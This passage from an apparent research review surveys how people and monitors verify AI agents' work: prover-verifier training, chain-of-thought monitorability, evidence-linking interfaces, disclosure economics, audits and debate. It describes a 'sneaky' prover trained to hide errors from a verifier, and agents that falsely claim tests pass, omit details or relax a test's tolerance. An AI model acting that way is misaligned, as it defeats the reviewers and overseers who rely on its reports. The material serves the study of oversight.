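2. The verifier learns to score the right solutions above the wrong ones.
3. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

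In the version that worked best, the reward depended on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. If *V*′ was positive, the prover received *V*′ when the solution suited its role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −*V*′ when it didn't. If *V*′ was zero or negative, the prover received −1. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round became a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a new one.

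The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, half of which were correct, and allowed 45 seconds for each. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected almost 16,000 judgments.

When the researchers trained the model only to get answers right, its solutions became longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging those from a less heavily trained model. With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those the model had written before training, and the model was much better at maths.

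But the helpful prover improved at maths only half as much as a model trained for correctness alone, reaching about 60% accuracy instead of 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

The easier solutions weren't always shorter. In one published example, a problem about the age of a girl's father, the original model's solution was two terse sentences. After five rounds of training, the solution was more than three times as long because it restated each fact before using it. A reader with 45 seconds may find that easier to follow than a brief solution that leaves out steps.

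The training also produced a model that was good at hiding mistakes, the sneaky prover, and contractors became worse at judging its solutions in later rounds. This result came from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer.

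| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single model, trained much as in 2024 | 22.3% |

The translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training. The experiment shows that the system kept its accuracy, but it doesn't show that reviewers would catch more mistakes, because Kim and Lee used small, old models and had no people check the solutions. The single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

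Applying this method to agents would be harder. Both studies needed problems with known answers, which many agent jobs lack. Kim and Lee also count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the steps differ. This is fine in arithmetic, where any valid proof is acceptable, but a self-report has to describe what the agent did. A translator trained only to preserve the result could turn a messy session into a tidy account of steps the agent never took.

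None of these experiments varied only the length of an agent's explanation and measured the catch rate. Steyvers and colleagues varied length, but their participants judged answers to exam and trivia questions. Meier and colleagues measured knowledge, and Kirchner and colleagues changed the model's training, which affected much more than length.

A direct test could plant faults in some sessions and give reviewers long or short self-reports, with or without the decisive detail. If reviewers rejected more faulty work with short reports that included the detail than with long reports that included it, without rejecting more sound work, brevity itself would have helped. The reports without the detail would show how much worse reviewers do when shortening removes it.

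### Longer reasoning for automated monitors

A second AI model can monitor an agent by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes as it works. The monitor can read 1,500 words in seconds, so a text that burdens a person may still be useful to the monitor.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of how easy a model's chain of thought is to monitor. Legibility is whether a person can follow it, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Cutting the reasoning to a tenth of its length might improve legibility but could easily reduce coverage. Emmons and colleagues found that several leading models scored well on both, though they didn't test models trying to evade a monitor. The measures don't include length, so the results don't show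 that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives a more exact condition. Monitoring an agent's written reasoning *Z* can help only if *Z* reveals something about the output *O* that the prompt *X* doesn't, which means that the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*) is above zero. Padding the reasoning doesn't increase this quantity.

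Suppose that *Z*′ is a summary written from *Z* alone. A standard result in information theory then gives

*I*(*Z*′; *O* | *X*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*)

A summary can't contain more information about the output than the reasoning it came from, so an ideal monitor would never do better with the summary. But real monitors have limited capacity, as does a person with six minutes to spare, and a shorter text may help both use more of the information that remains.

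A company could keep the full reasoning for the monitor and give the developer a separate short message. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar separation, but their reason is that training the reasoning itself to be legible could make a model less accurate or encourage it to hide its intentions. The developer would still rely on whatever wrote the short message to mention the change to the rounding error.

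## Do structured explanations with linked evidence help reviewers find errors?

A designer can break an agent's explanation into parts, rather than shorten it, and link each part to the page, command or screenshot that supports it. The reviewer then spends less time searching for evidence and should have more attention left for judging it. In the small studies so far, some of these designs have made reviewers faster and more confident, but they haven't clearly helped reviewers reject more wrong answers.

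The most direct evidence comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three studies used a browsing agent called Magentic-UI.

### What people missed in the full trace

In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser or try again, but one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were still wrong.

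In the aquarium task, the agent had to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes if they visited four times a year. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

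Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. Reviewers who do this won't notice that a ticket price is an estimate, because it looks like any other price. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, but decided "I'm just gonna trust it".

This study tested only one display, so it can't show how many of these errors people would have caught with a shorter or better organised trace.

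### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising a finished job. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A citation format gave a short written justification in which names and actions linked to screenshots. A specification gave a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet, such as a train ticket being for a Friday, and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as a museum membership not covering guests.

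| Format | Wrong outputs judged correctly (of 23) | Right outputs judged correctly (of 12) | Average time, wrong outputs | Average time, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 (39%) | 11 (92%) | 427 s | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 (52%) | 10 (83%) | 294 s | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 (65%) | 12 (100%) | 542 s | 525 s |

People using the specification did best on both wrong and right outputs, so the format didn't simply make them stricter. But each format had its own three tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a right output, and the specification may have had the easiest ones. Individual tasks seem to have mattered a good deal, since people using citations took almost twice as long on their one right output as on the wrong ones. The specification's lead over the flowchart on wrong outputs was also only six answers.

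The percentages also don't exactly measure how often participants caught errors, because participants could answer "Insufficient information to confirm", and the first author decided for which tasks that answer counted as correct.

Participants took over two minutes longer with the specification than with the other formats. Some couldn't see how its separate items fitted into what the agent had done, so they went back to the original trace. This happened eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. Some of the specification's advantage may have come from making people read the trace, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing whether the loss of context encourages people to think harder.

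Participants seemed to distinguish between what they liked and what helped them check. On average, they ranked the full trace last of the four displays for overall preference, but first for checking an answer because of its detail.

### Faster and more confident

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to highlighted text and screenshots.

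Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the outputs were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks and their order across the two displays. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
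| Correct judgments (of 48) | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Average time per judgment | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong output | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right output (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught 54% of the wrong outputs with either display. Their overall accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the new interface, entirely because of two correct outputs that participants had rejected when they used the ordinary trace. When participants rejected a wrong output, they took 41 seconds less with the new interface.

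The change in confidence could matter more than the small change in accuracy. With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident in the wrong outputs they accepted than in the right ones. A manager could have sent the approvals people were least confident in to a second reviewer and probably caught some of the mistakes. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both, so the manager could not have used confidence to choose which approvals to recheck.

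Twelve people are too few to measure any of these effects well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report them as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread, corrected for small samples. For accuracy, *g* was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface might have made judgments moderately worse or much better. For the time spent on correctly rejected outputs, the interval ran from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. For confidence in wrongly accepted outputs, *g* was 0.85, and the interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. The calculation also treats each judgment as coming from a different person, although some participants contributed several.

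Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves. This could have hidden a difference between the displays, since a person who finds the answer on their own doesn't need either one. Several said they wouldn't go to this effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

### Ticks and assumptions

A checklist can reassure a reviewer just as a list of sensible steps can. One participant accepted a set of results because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. But an agent can fail to meet a sensible requirement. People also tended to check the parts they could be sure about, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium job, for example, the agent could multiply correctly but use a guessed price.

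The green ticks could also be wrong. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so the interface ticked any requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met. In the running example, "Create the tables before anything queries them" would have had a green tick linked to the agent's edit. The reviewer could click the link and find a real edit, but the server would still have no tables. A tick would be more informative if it depended on a restart of the server.

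One participant complained that a tick made the system look "100% confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence, but they didn't test a version without them.

Unlike the ticks, the list of assumptions showed users choices that the agent had made for them. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State. For the aquarium, where residents had to tick a box, it consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but a parent who reads "assumes you are not a Washington resident" can object immediately. A log of actions wouldn't show that assumption, because it has no entry for a box the agent left alone.

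In the second study, participants praised the list of assumptions, and at least two used it to find errors. A similar list could also help with omissions in coding work. If it included "payments may be off by up to a dollar", the developer from the earlier example would learn about the changed rounding error without searching the log.

However, someone has to recognise a choice as an assumption before it can go on the list. The researchers did this by hand, and software might miss important assumptions. Two participants became suspicious when a list was short or empty, which seems sensible, but a long list could still omit an important one.

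None of the displays could show people whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. Every participant in the third study thought the agent had searched too little on at least one task. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

### Live pages instead of screenshots

A link to a web page often doesn't show what the agent saw. If the agent searched for apartments, filtered them for students and sorted them by price, the link may open the same site with none of those settings. The reviewer then has to redo the search before she can check the results.

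*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a system that opens the pages with the settings restored. Two researchers first went through 96 runs by web agents and marked each step a reviewer would need to trace or verify the answer. On average, a reviewer needed only 3.1 of the 12.3 steps in a run (25%). The others included loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

The labelling took about 20 hours, or more than 12 minutes a run, which is longer than most people would spend on the review itself. HANSEL automates it:

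1. Software converts the log into a standard list of steps. Each step has what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the web address.
2. The software groups consecutive steps at the same address into one page.
3. A language model receives the user's question, the agent's answer and the pages. It selects the pages that contributed to the answer and the relevant text or settings on each one, leaving out blocked pages and abandoned plans.
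4. The interface opens the selected pages live, repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters, and highlights the evidence in red.

In one run, a user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searched Highland Park. With HANSEL, the reviewer can see the highlighted location, correct it on the page and get new results that keep the student filter and the sorting by price.

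The model selected 227 pages, and about 182 of them were among the 211 that the researchers had marked as evidence. So 80% of the pages it selected were evidence (precision), and it found 86% of the evidence pages (recall).

It is much worse for the model to miss an evidence page than to include an irrelevant one. An irrelevant page wastes a few seconds, and the reviewer can see that it is irrelevant, but nothing on the screen shows her that a page is missing. If each page independently has a 14% chance of being missed, a run with two evidence pages has about a one-in-four chance of losing at least one. The missing page might be the one where the agent picked the wrong location.

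Even perfect recall would leave some gaps, because the model looks only for pages that led to the agent's answer. Suppose the agent sees a cheaper apartment, can't load its page and picks another. The reviewer would want to know about the cheaper apartment, but the instructions tell the model to leave out blocked pages and abandoned plans. HANSEL can at least expose an answer with no evidence behind it. In one run, the agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar from its own "domain knowledge" instead of a page it had visited, and an empty evidence screen would make this obvious.

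Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people, who each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for four answers, and for the other four they had the agent's answer with ordinary source links. They could see the full list of the agent's steps in both cases.

| | Answer with source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, correct final answers | 168 s | 130 s |
| Correct final answer when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
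| Correct final answer when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Correct final answer overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy wasn't. When the agent was wrong, participants with HANSEL submitted the right answer 19 times out of 28, compared with 17 without it. This measure is stricter than counting how often participants rejected an error, because someone who noticed the mistake but gave another wrong answer counted as failing.

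Screen recordings help explain the time saved. In half the successful trials with HANSEL, participants finished without leaving its interface. With source links, they nearly always went to an outside browser, and some started there and repeated the whole search. Repeating the search is slow, but it can help the reviewer find something the agent never looked at. Checking the agent's own pages is quicker partly because the reviewer follows the agent's route. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct. This didn't lower overall accuracy in the experiment.

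Quicker checks might also lead reviewers to check more answers. By the cost-benefit rule from earlier, cutting 38 seconds from a check makes it worth doing at a lower error rate. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because participants had to check all eight answers in both conditions, with a researcher present.

Across the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and the HANSEL study, people dealt correctly with 32 of 52 wrong outputs using the new interfaces and 30 of 52 using the old ones. The studies scored success differently, so these totals are only a rough guide. An experiment would need about 350 judgments of wrong outputs with each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, and more if each person made many of the judgments.

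### Understanding the work and finding the fault

The largest improvement in accuracy was in a test of how well people could read an agent's trace. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a diagram. Larger or darker nodes mark actions that took more time or text, and failed actions are red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about traces from real coding sessions, five with the diagrams and five with an ordinary terminal log. They got 95% right with the diagrams and 76% with the log, and averaged 44 seconds per question with the diagrams and 100 with the log.

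Those are large and statistically significant gains. But the questions covered understanding what the agent had done, locating errors and finding their causes, and the researchers report only combined results. Asking where an error occurred also reveals that one exists, whereas a reviewer first has to suspect it.

The red marks are useful when the software records a failure. One VibeTrace user had asked an agent to research two designs and present them on a web page, and he saw three red marks. The first was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm. The other two led him to discover that the agent hadn't produced the page because it didn't have permission to write files. In the running example, the edit and the build both succeeded, so the diagram would not have marked the agent's mistake in red.

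*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured understanding and error detection separately. Its system, ReTrace, divides a model's written reasoning into labelled phases with summaries that open to show the original text. Eighteen people used the raw text and two versions of ReTrace, a timeline and a set of nested boxes.

People wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with both versions, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2 instead of 1. They also estimated more accurately how much of the reasoning the model had spent checking its work. Their estimates were typically off by 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and by only 0.3 with the diagrams, which displayed the percentage. People reported a significantly lower workload with the boxes than with the raw text, but the time they took didn't differ significantly.

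With the raw text, 17 of 18 people correctly judged whether the model's answer was right, compared with 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, including one about adding up sales over two months, so nobody needed the reasoning to check the answer. The experiment shows that people can understand a model's reasoning better without judging its answer any better, but it can't show whether ReTrace would help with a hard problem.

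### Links that nobody opens

Linked evidence may reassure people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some people got citations found by searching the web for the answer's text, while others got random citations from earlier participants' questions.

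People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although random citations increased trust less than relevant ones. Five citations increased trust no more than one did.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over it to see its web address, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). They put less trust in the answers they checked. When the citations they checked were random, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Random citations apparently no longer raised trust in the answers people checked.

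People may have checked because they already doubted the answer, so we can't conclude that checking corrected their trust. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that doubt came first, because they expected people to monitor a source less when they trust it. Hovering also showed only the address, so these readers hadn't necessarily compared the answer with the page.

The experiment measured trust but not whether people accepted wrong answers, so the extra trust may often have been deserved. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, people with relevant sources accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Links in agents' explanations could help reviewers in the same way, or they could raise trust without helping reviewers find errors. A developer who sees a link beside "All tests pass" may feel reassured whether it leads to a test run or only to a search of the test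 files.

### Is verification all that matters?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that explanations often fail to help because they are useful only as far as they let a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. An explanation can do this without describing how the AI reasoned or being easy to interpret. Fok adds that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, so people and AI advisers will rarely do better together than either would alone.

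Much of the evidence fits this theory. The highlighted maze routes helped because a wrong one visibly crossed a wall. ReTrace made reasoning easier to follow without improving judgments of the answer. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the links let people confirm individual facts but not that the agent had searched everywhere it should have, and the share of errors they caught didn't change. Random citations raised trust without verifying anything, which is consistent with the theory because raising trust isn't the same as improving decisions.

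The HANSEL results fit the theory less well. HANSEL made verification quicker and, according to its users, much easier, but accuracy rose by only seven points, which could be chance. A plausible defense of the theory is that people without HANSEL could already verify most answers, because they had up to five minutes and a browser. HANSEL would then have made verification easier without letting people verify much that they couldn't before. If this is right, accuracy should improve more when reviewers have only a minute.

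Fok's theory fits lists of assumptions less well. A parent who learns that the agent assumed she lived outside Washington State has found out that it answered a slightly different question from the one she meant to ask, but she hasn't verified its answer. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people also changed their minds about what they wanted as the results came in. Fok's theory is about predictions that are either correct or incorrect, and many tasks given to agents aren't that well defined at the start.

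The theory would be true by definition if researchers called an explanation verifiable whenever it turned out to help. They could avoid this by first measuring how long a careful person needs to find a planted error with each explanation, then testing whether busy reviewers catch more errors with the explanations that were fastest to check. The maze experiments came close to this, since the researchers chose in advance which routes would be easier to check.

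The table lists each design and what it was compared with. Of the studies listed, only those on the specification formats, the linked requirements and HANSEL measured how people judged a mix of right and wrong answers from agents.

| Design and study | People | Time | Accuracy | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart, citation and specification (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 | 391 s, 390 s and 525 s | 39%, 52% and 65% on wrong outputs | Not measured |
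| Linked requirements and assumptions (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 | 221 s, against 233 s | 77%, against 73% | 4.8 out of 7 in wrongly accepted outputs, against 3.6 |
| HANSEL (Zhang and colleagues) | 14 | 130 s, against 168 s, for correct final answers | 82%, against 75% | 6.1 out of 7, against 4.8 |
| VibeTrace (Yan and colleagues) | 20 | 44 s, against 100 s | 95%, against 76%, on questions about traces | Not measured |
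| ReTrace (Felder and colleagues) | 18 | No significant difference | 94% (boxes) and 89% (timeline), against 94%, on easy problems | Median of 5 (boxes) and 4 (timeline) out of 5, against 5 |
| Citations (Ding and colleagues) | 303 | Not compared | Not measured | Higher trust, even with random citations |

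## When can an explanation that costs almost nothing to write still be informative?

A reader can learn something from a message without checking it if the message is harder for a dishonest sender to produce than for an honest one. Michael Spence built a model of the job market on this idea in 1973. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if less able people find studying harder, a degree can help employers tell the two groups apart, even when the course taught nothing useful.

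A long account of work used to be some evidence that the work had been done. Suppose a developer gains $40 if a colleague accepts her work. Describing tests she ran takes ten minutes, worth $10 of her time, while inventing a convincing account takes an hour, worth $60. She would write the account only if she had run the tests, so her colleague can infer that she did. An agent can write either version for four cents, so the colleague can't infer the same from its account. Raising the price of tokens wouldn't help, because true and false accounts would both cost more.

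Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the reader can't check. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) takes the idea from a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. Cheap talk can be useful if the sender wants the reader to reach the right conclusion, as when a friend says which train to catch. But a sender who gains from one particular conclusion, whether or not it's true, will say whatever supports it, so a sensible reader learns nothing from the message.

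An agent's training may have rewarded accurate reports, reports that raters liked, or some mixture. A reviewer can't tell which from the message. Unless she has some other reason to trust the agent, the message is useful only to the extent that she or someone else can check it.

### What a reader can infer from silence

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who can stay silent but can't lie without being caught, because the reader can verify whatever they disclose. They concluded that a sceptical reader would learn almost everything.

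Suppose three agents do the same job, and their work is worth $100, $60 and $20. Each can attach a genuine test log that shows what its work is worth, or attach nothing. Each tries to get the reviewer to value its work as highly as possible.

| Agents the reviewer expects to stay silent | Average value of their work | Who gains by attaching the log? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $60 | The agent with $100 work |
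| Those with $60 and $20 work | $40 | The agent with $60 work |
| Only the one with $20 work | $20 | Nobody |

The reviewer now knows what all three pieces of work are worth, including the one with no log. Economists call this process unravelling.

It depends on the agents knowing how good their work is. The agent in the running example didn't know that its edit had created no tables. Suppose half of all agents don't know what their work is worth and have no log to attach. Their work is worth $60 on average, so the average for all silent agents is $50. An agent that knows its work is worth only $20 can now gain $30 by staying silent.

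The reviewer also has to know what an agent could have disclosed. A typical self-report leaves out more than 50 actions, and she can't treat every omission as bad news. She could instead require each report to answer a few standard questions, such as whether the agent changed any test. A blank answer would then be suspicious. The question about tests would have drawn attention to the relaxed rounding error from the earlier example. She could also check the answer against the list of changed files.

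### Readers who aren't sceptical enough

Real readers are often too trusting when information is missing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. Repeated feedback brought play closer to what the theory predicts. Reviewers of agents get little feedback of this kind, because they may never discover what a report left out.

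Forcing senders to disclose the truth doesn't solve the problem if they can make the truth tedious to read. General Electric's annual filing for 2014 ran to 103,484 words, which takes about seven hours to read at 240 words a minute. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) tested this tactic with 294 people over 30 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose how many numbers, from 1 to 20, the report would contain. A computer then filled the report with positive and negative numbers that always added up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the total. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

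If receivers had treated long reports with enough suspicion, every sender with a number above 1 should have sent it as a single figure. Senders with high numbers mostly did, but those with low numbers chose long sums.

| Secret number | Most common report length | Average error in the receiver's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 numbers | 1.18 too high |
| 2 | 20 numbers | 0.94 too high |
| 9 | 1 number | 0.37 too low |
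| 10 | 1 number | 0.40 too low |

Some of this error arises because guesses had to be between 1 and 10. But receivers also guessed too high when senders hid middling numbers in long reports, so senders benefited from hiding those too. Receivers earned roughly 30% less than they would have under full disclosure.

Both players learned the true number after every round. Receivers' mistakes became smaller, but senders with low numbers kept writing long reports. Feedback had worked much better against silence than it did against long reports.

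After the game, participants estimated that the average number behind reports of 16 to 20 figures was 2.5. The true average was 3.6, and their guesses during the game had averaged 4.2. They apparently knew that long reports meant bad news, and even exaggerated how bad, yet guessed too high when they saw one. Only 12.6% of participants naively expected the numbers behind long reports to be better than they were. Jin and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one reason for the high guesses. A receiver who hurriedly adds 20 figures and gets 7 should doubt her arithmetic, because senders seldom hide a 7 in a long report. About a third of those who took a maths test overestimated their score. However, nobody paid participants for the accuracy of their post-game estimates, so these may not match the beliefs they used while playing.

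A reviewer could easily make the same mistake by trusting her own quick reading of a message, even though she knows that agents' messages often hide problems. But she shouldn't treat length itself as a bad sign. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) describes complex text in companies' reports to investors as sometimes obscuring results and sometimes giving useful information. An agent may write at length out of a habit from training or because it has many assumptions to declare, and penalising every long message would discourage it from declaring them.

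### How often must someone check?

A reviewer who can't check every message can check some at random and penalise the misstatements she finds. Let *a* be the share of messages she audits, *d* the chance that an audit finds a misstatement, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from misstating. An agent that responds to these incentives won't misstate if

*a* × *d* × *F* > *G*

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 20 and a 50% chance of detection, she has to audit more than 10% of messages. In the table, the gain stays at 1 and the other values vary.

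| Penalty | Chance that an audit finds the misstatement | Audit rate must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 90% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | No rate is high enough |

Auditing all 80 messages that ten agents can write in a day would take 62 hours, but auditing one in ten takes about six, which one person could do. The auditor has to pick the messages after the agents have written them, since an agent that could predict which messages would be audited would only need to be accurate in those.

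An auditor is much more likely to detect a false claim about a commit than an omission, so the same 10% audit rate could deter such claims but do little about omissions. It might even encourage omissions, as Yang and colleagues warned, so an audit has to penalise them too.

Audits can also improve honest reports. An agent that isn't sure whether its edit worked faces a penalty if it claims success and is wrong. Restarting the server to check takes very little effort, so even a small expected penalty could make it worthwhile.

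### What counts as a penalty for an agent?

In training, the penalty for a misstatement is a lower reward. The developer can make it as large as she likes, whereas a fine is limited by what a person can pay. But the penalty changes only how later versions of the model behave, not the message that was penalized. It also discourages only the misstatements that auditors detect, and may teach the model to produce more of the kinds they miss.

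Once an agent is in use, its owner can take away its permissions. This limits the damage it can do next time, whether or not it deters anything. The prospect of losing permissions would deter the agent only if training had made the model act to keep them, and the agent in a new session may have no record that permissions were taken away in an earlier one.

Liability can work even if the agent doesn't care about money, because the penalty falls on the developer, who can change the model or the software around it. Suppose the developer owes $1,000 for each false "All tests pass" that an auditor finds, and auditors examine 1% of messages and catch half the false claims in them. Each false claim then costs the developer $5 on average. If making the software run the tests before each report costs ten cents, the developer saves money when more than 2% of reports would otherwise contain the false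 claim.

### Rejecting claims that nobody can check

Bańka and Chudziak combine audits with a rule against silence. In their design, an explanation consists of typed claims, which software can check, and a short text that gives context. They tested it on two agents running GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. A Trader proposed financial trades and a Risk Manager accepted or rejected them.

The Trader declared the purpose of the trade, whether its risk and its exposure to price changes were within their limits, and how confident the Trader was. The Risk Manager audited each proposal with a set probability and rejected it if the audit failed. It also rejected proposals with missing claims unless the reported figures were comfortably within the limits. This rule builds scepticism into the Risk Manager, so no reader has to remember to be suspicious.

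Each setting had 1,000 trades. With the claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of borderline proposals at every audit rate. Without them, it approved about 9% when it did no audits and none when it audited everything. The table shows the average combined payoff in borderline cases, after subtracting the costs of writing and auditing.

| Audit rate | With claims and text | With the proposal alone |
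|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 1.54 | −0.07 |

These results are less impressive than they look. Every borderline trade in the experiment complied with the limits, so a Risk Manager that approved everything would have scored 100% on those trades. The proposals without claims did badly largely because the rules required the Risk Manager to reject them. The combined payoff was highest when there were no audits.

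The better measure is the share of approved trades that broke the limits, which was between 0% and 1.2% in the tests that varied incentives and audit budgets. Bańka and Chudziak attribute this low rate to the threat of audits, but their own model doesn't support that. In it, a Trader caught misreporting incurs a penalty *L* and loses the gain *V*. If true and false reports take the same effort to write, a Trader does at least as well by reporting honestly only when the chance of detection is at least *V*/(*V* + *L*). Auditing 30% of proposals can't detect more than 30% of misreports.

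| Gain | Penalty | Detection needed | Highest possible detection | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 30% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 30% | 0.4% |

Misreporting should have been advantageous in two of the three cases, but bad approvals hardly increased. GPT-4.1 may have reported honestly most of the time, regardless of the incentives.

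The results for audits that check fewer claims are also hard to interpret. When the Risk Manager checked all four claims, 26% of audits failed, but none failed when it checked one at random. Checking one claim should have produced failures at least a quarter as often, in about 6% of audits, unless most failures appeared only when the Risk Manager compared claims with each other. Bad approvals stayed low with one claim checked, but since those checks never caught anything, this can't show that they had a deterrent effect.

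Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that their audits had access to a perfect record of the truth and that they didn't test free text without typed claims. So the experiment shows that the format can work between two agents when software has the right answer, but not how much the structure adds to an ordinary written explanation.

### Short proofs and long arguments

Checking a claim takes little work when it comes with a short proof. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check 83 and 97 with one multiplication. Computer scientists call such a proof a certificate. An input that crashes a program is a certificate that the program has a bug, and the reader doesn't need to trust whoever found it. A claim that a program never crashes rarely comes with such a short proof.

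Several imperfect checks together can be almost as reliable as a proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person should accept an AI system's claim only because it passed checks that each have a known limit on the chance of passing a false claim. If that limit is 50%, a false claim will pass ten independent checks less than once in a thousand attempts. An agent's own tests are hard to make independent, though, since ten tests built on the same wrong assumption may all pass.

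For longer arguments, researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large pull request. One system defends the code, and the other says that one function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the live service uses, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the code.

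If each round halves the part in dispute, a million-step argument shrinks to one step in about 20 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) likewise predicts that the judge's work grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But the theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is not yet known whether real language models would behave this way.

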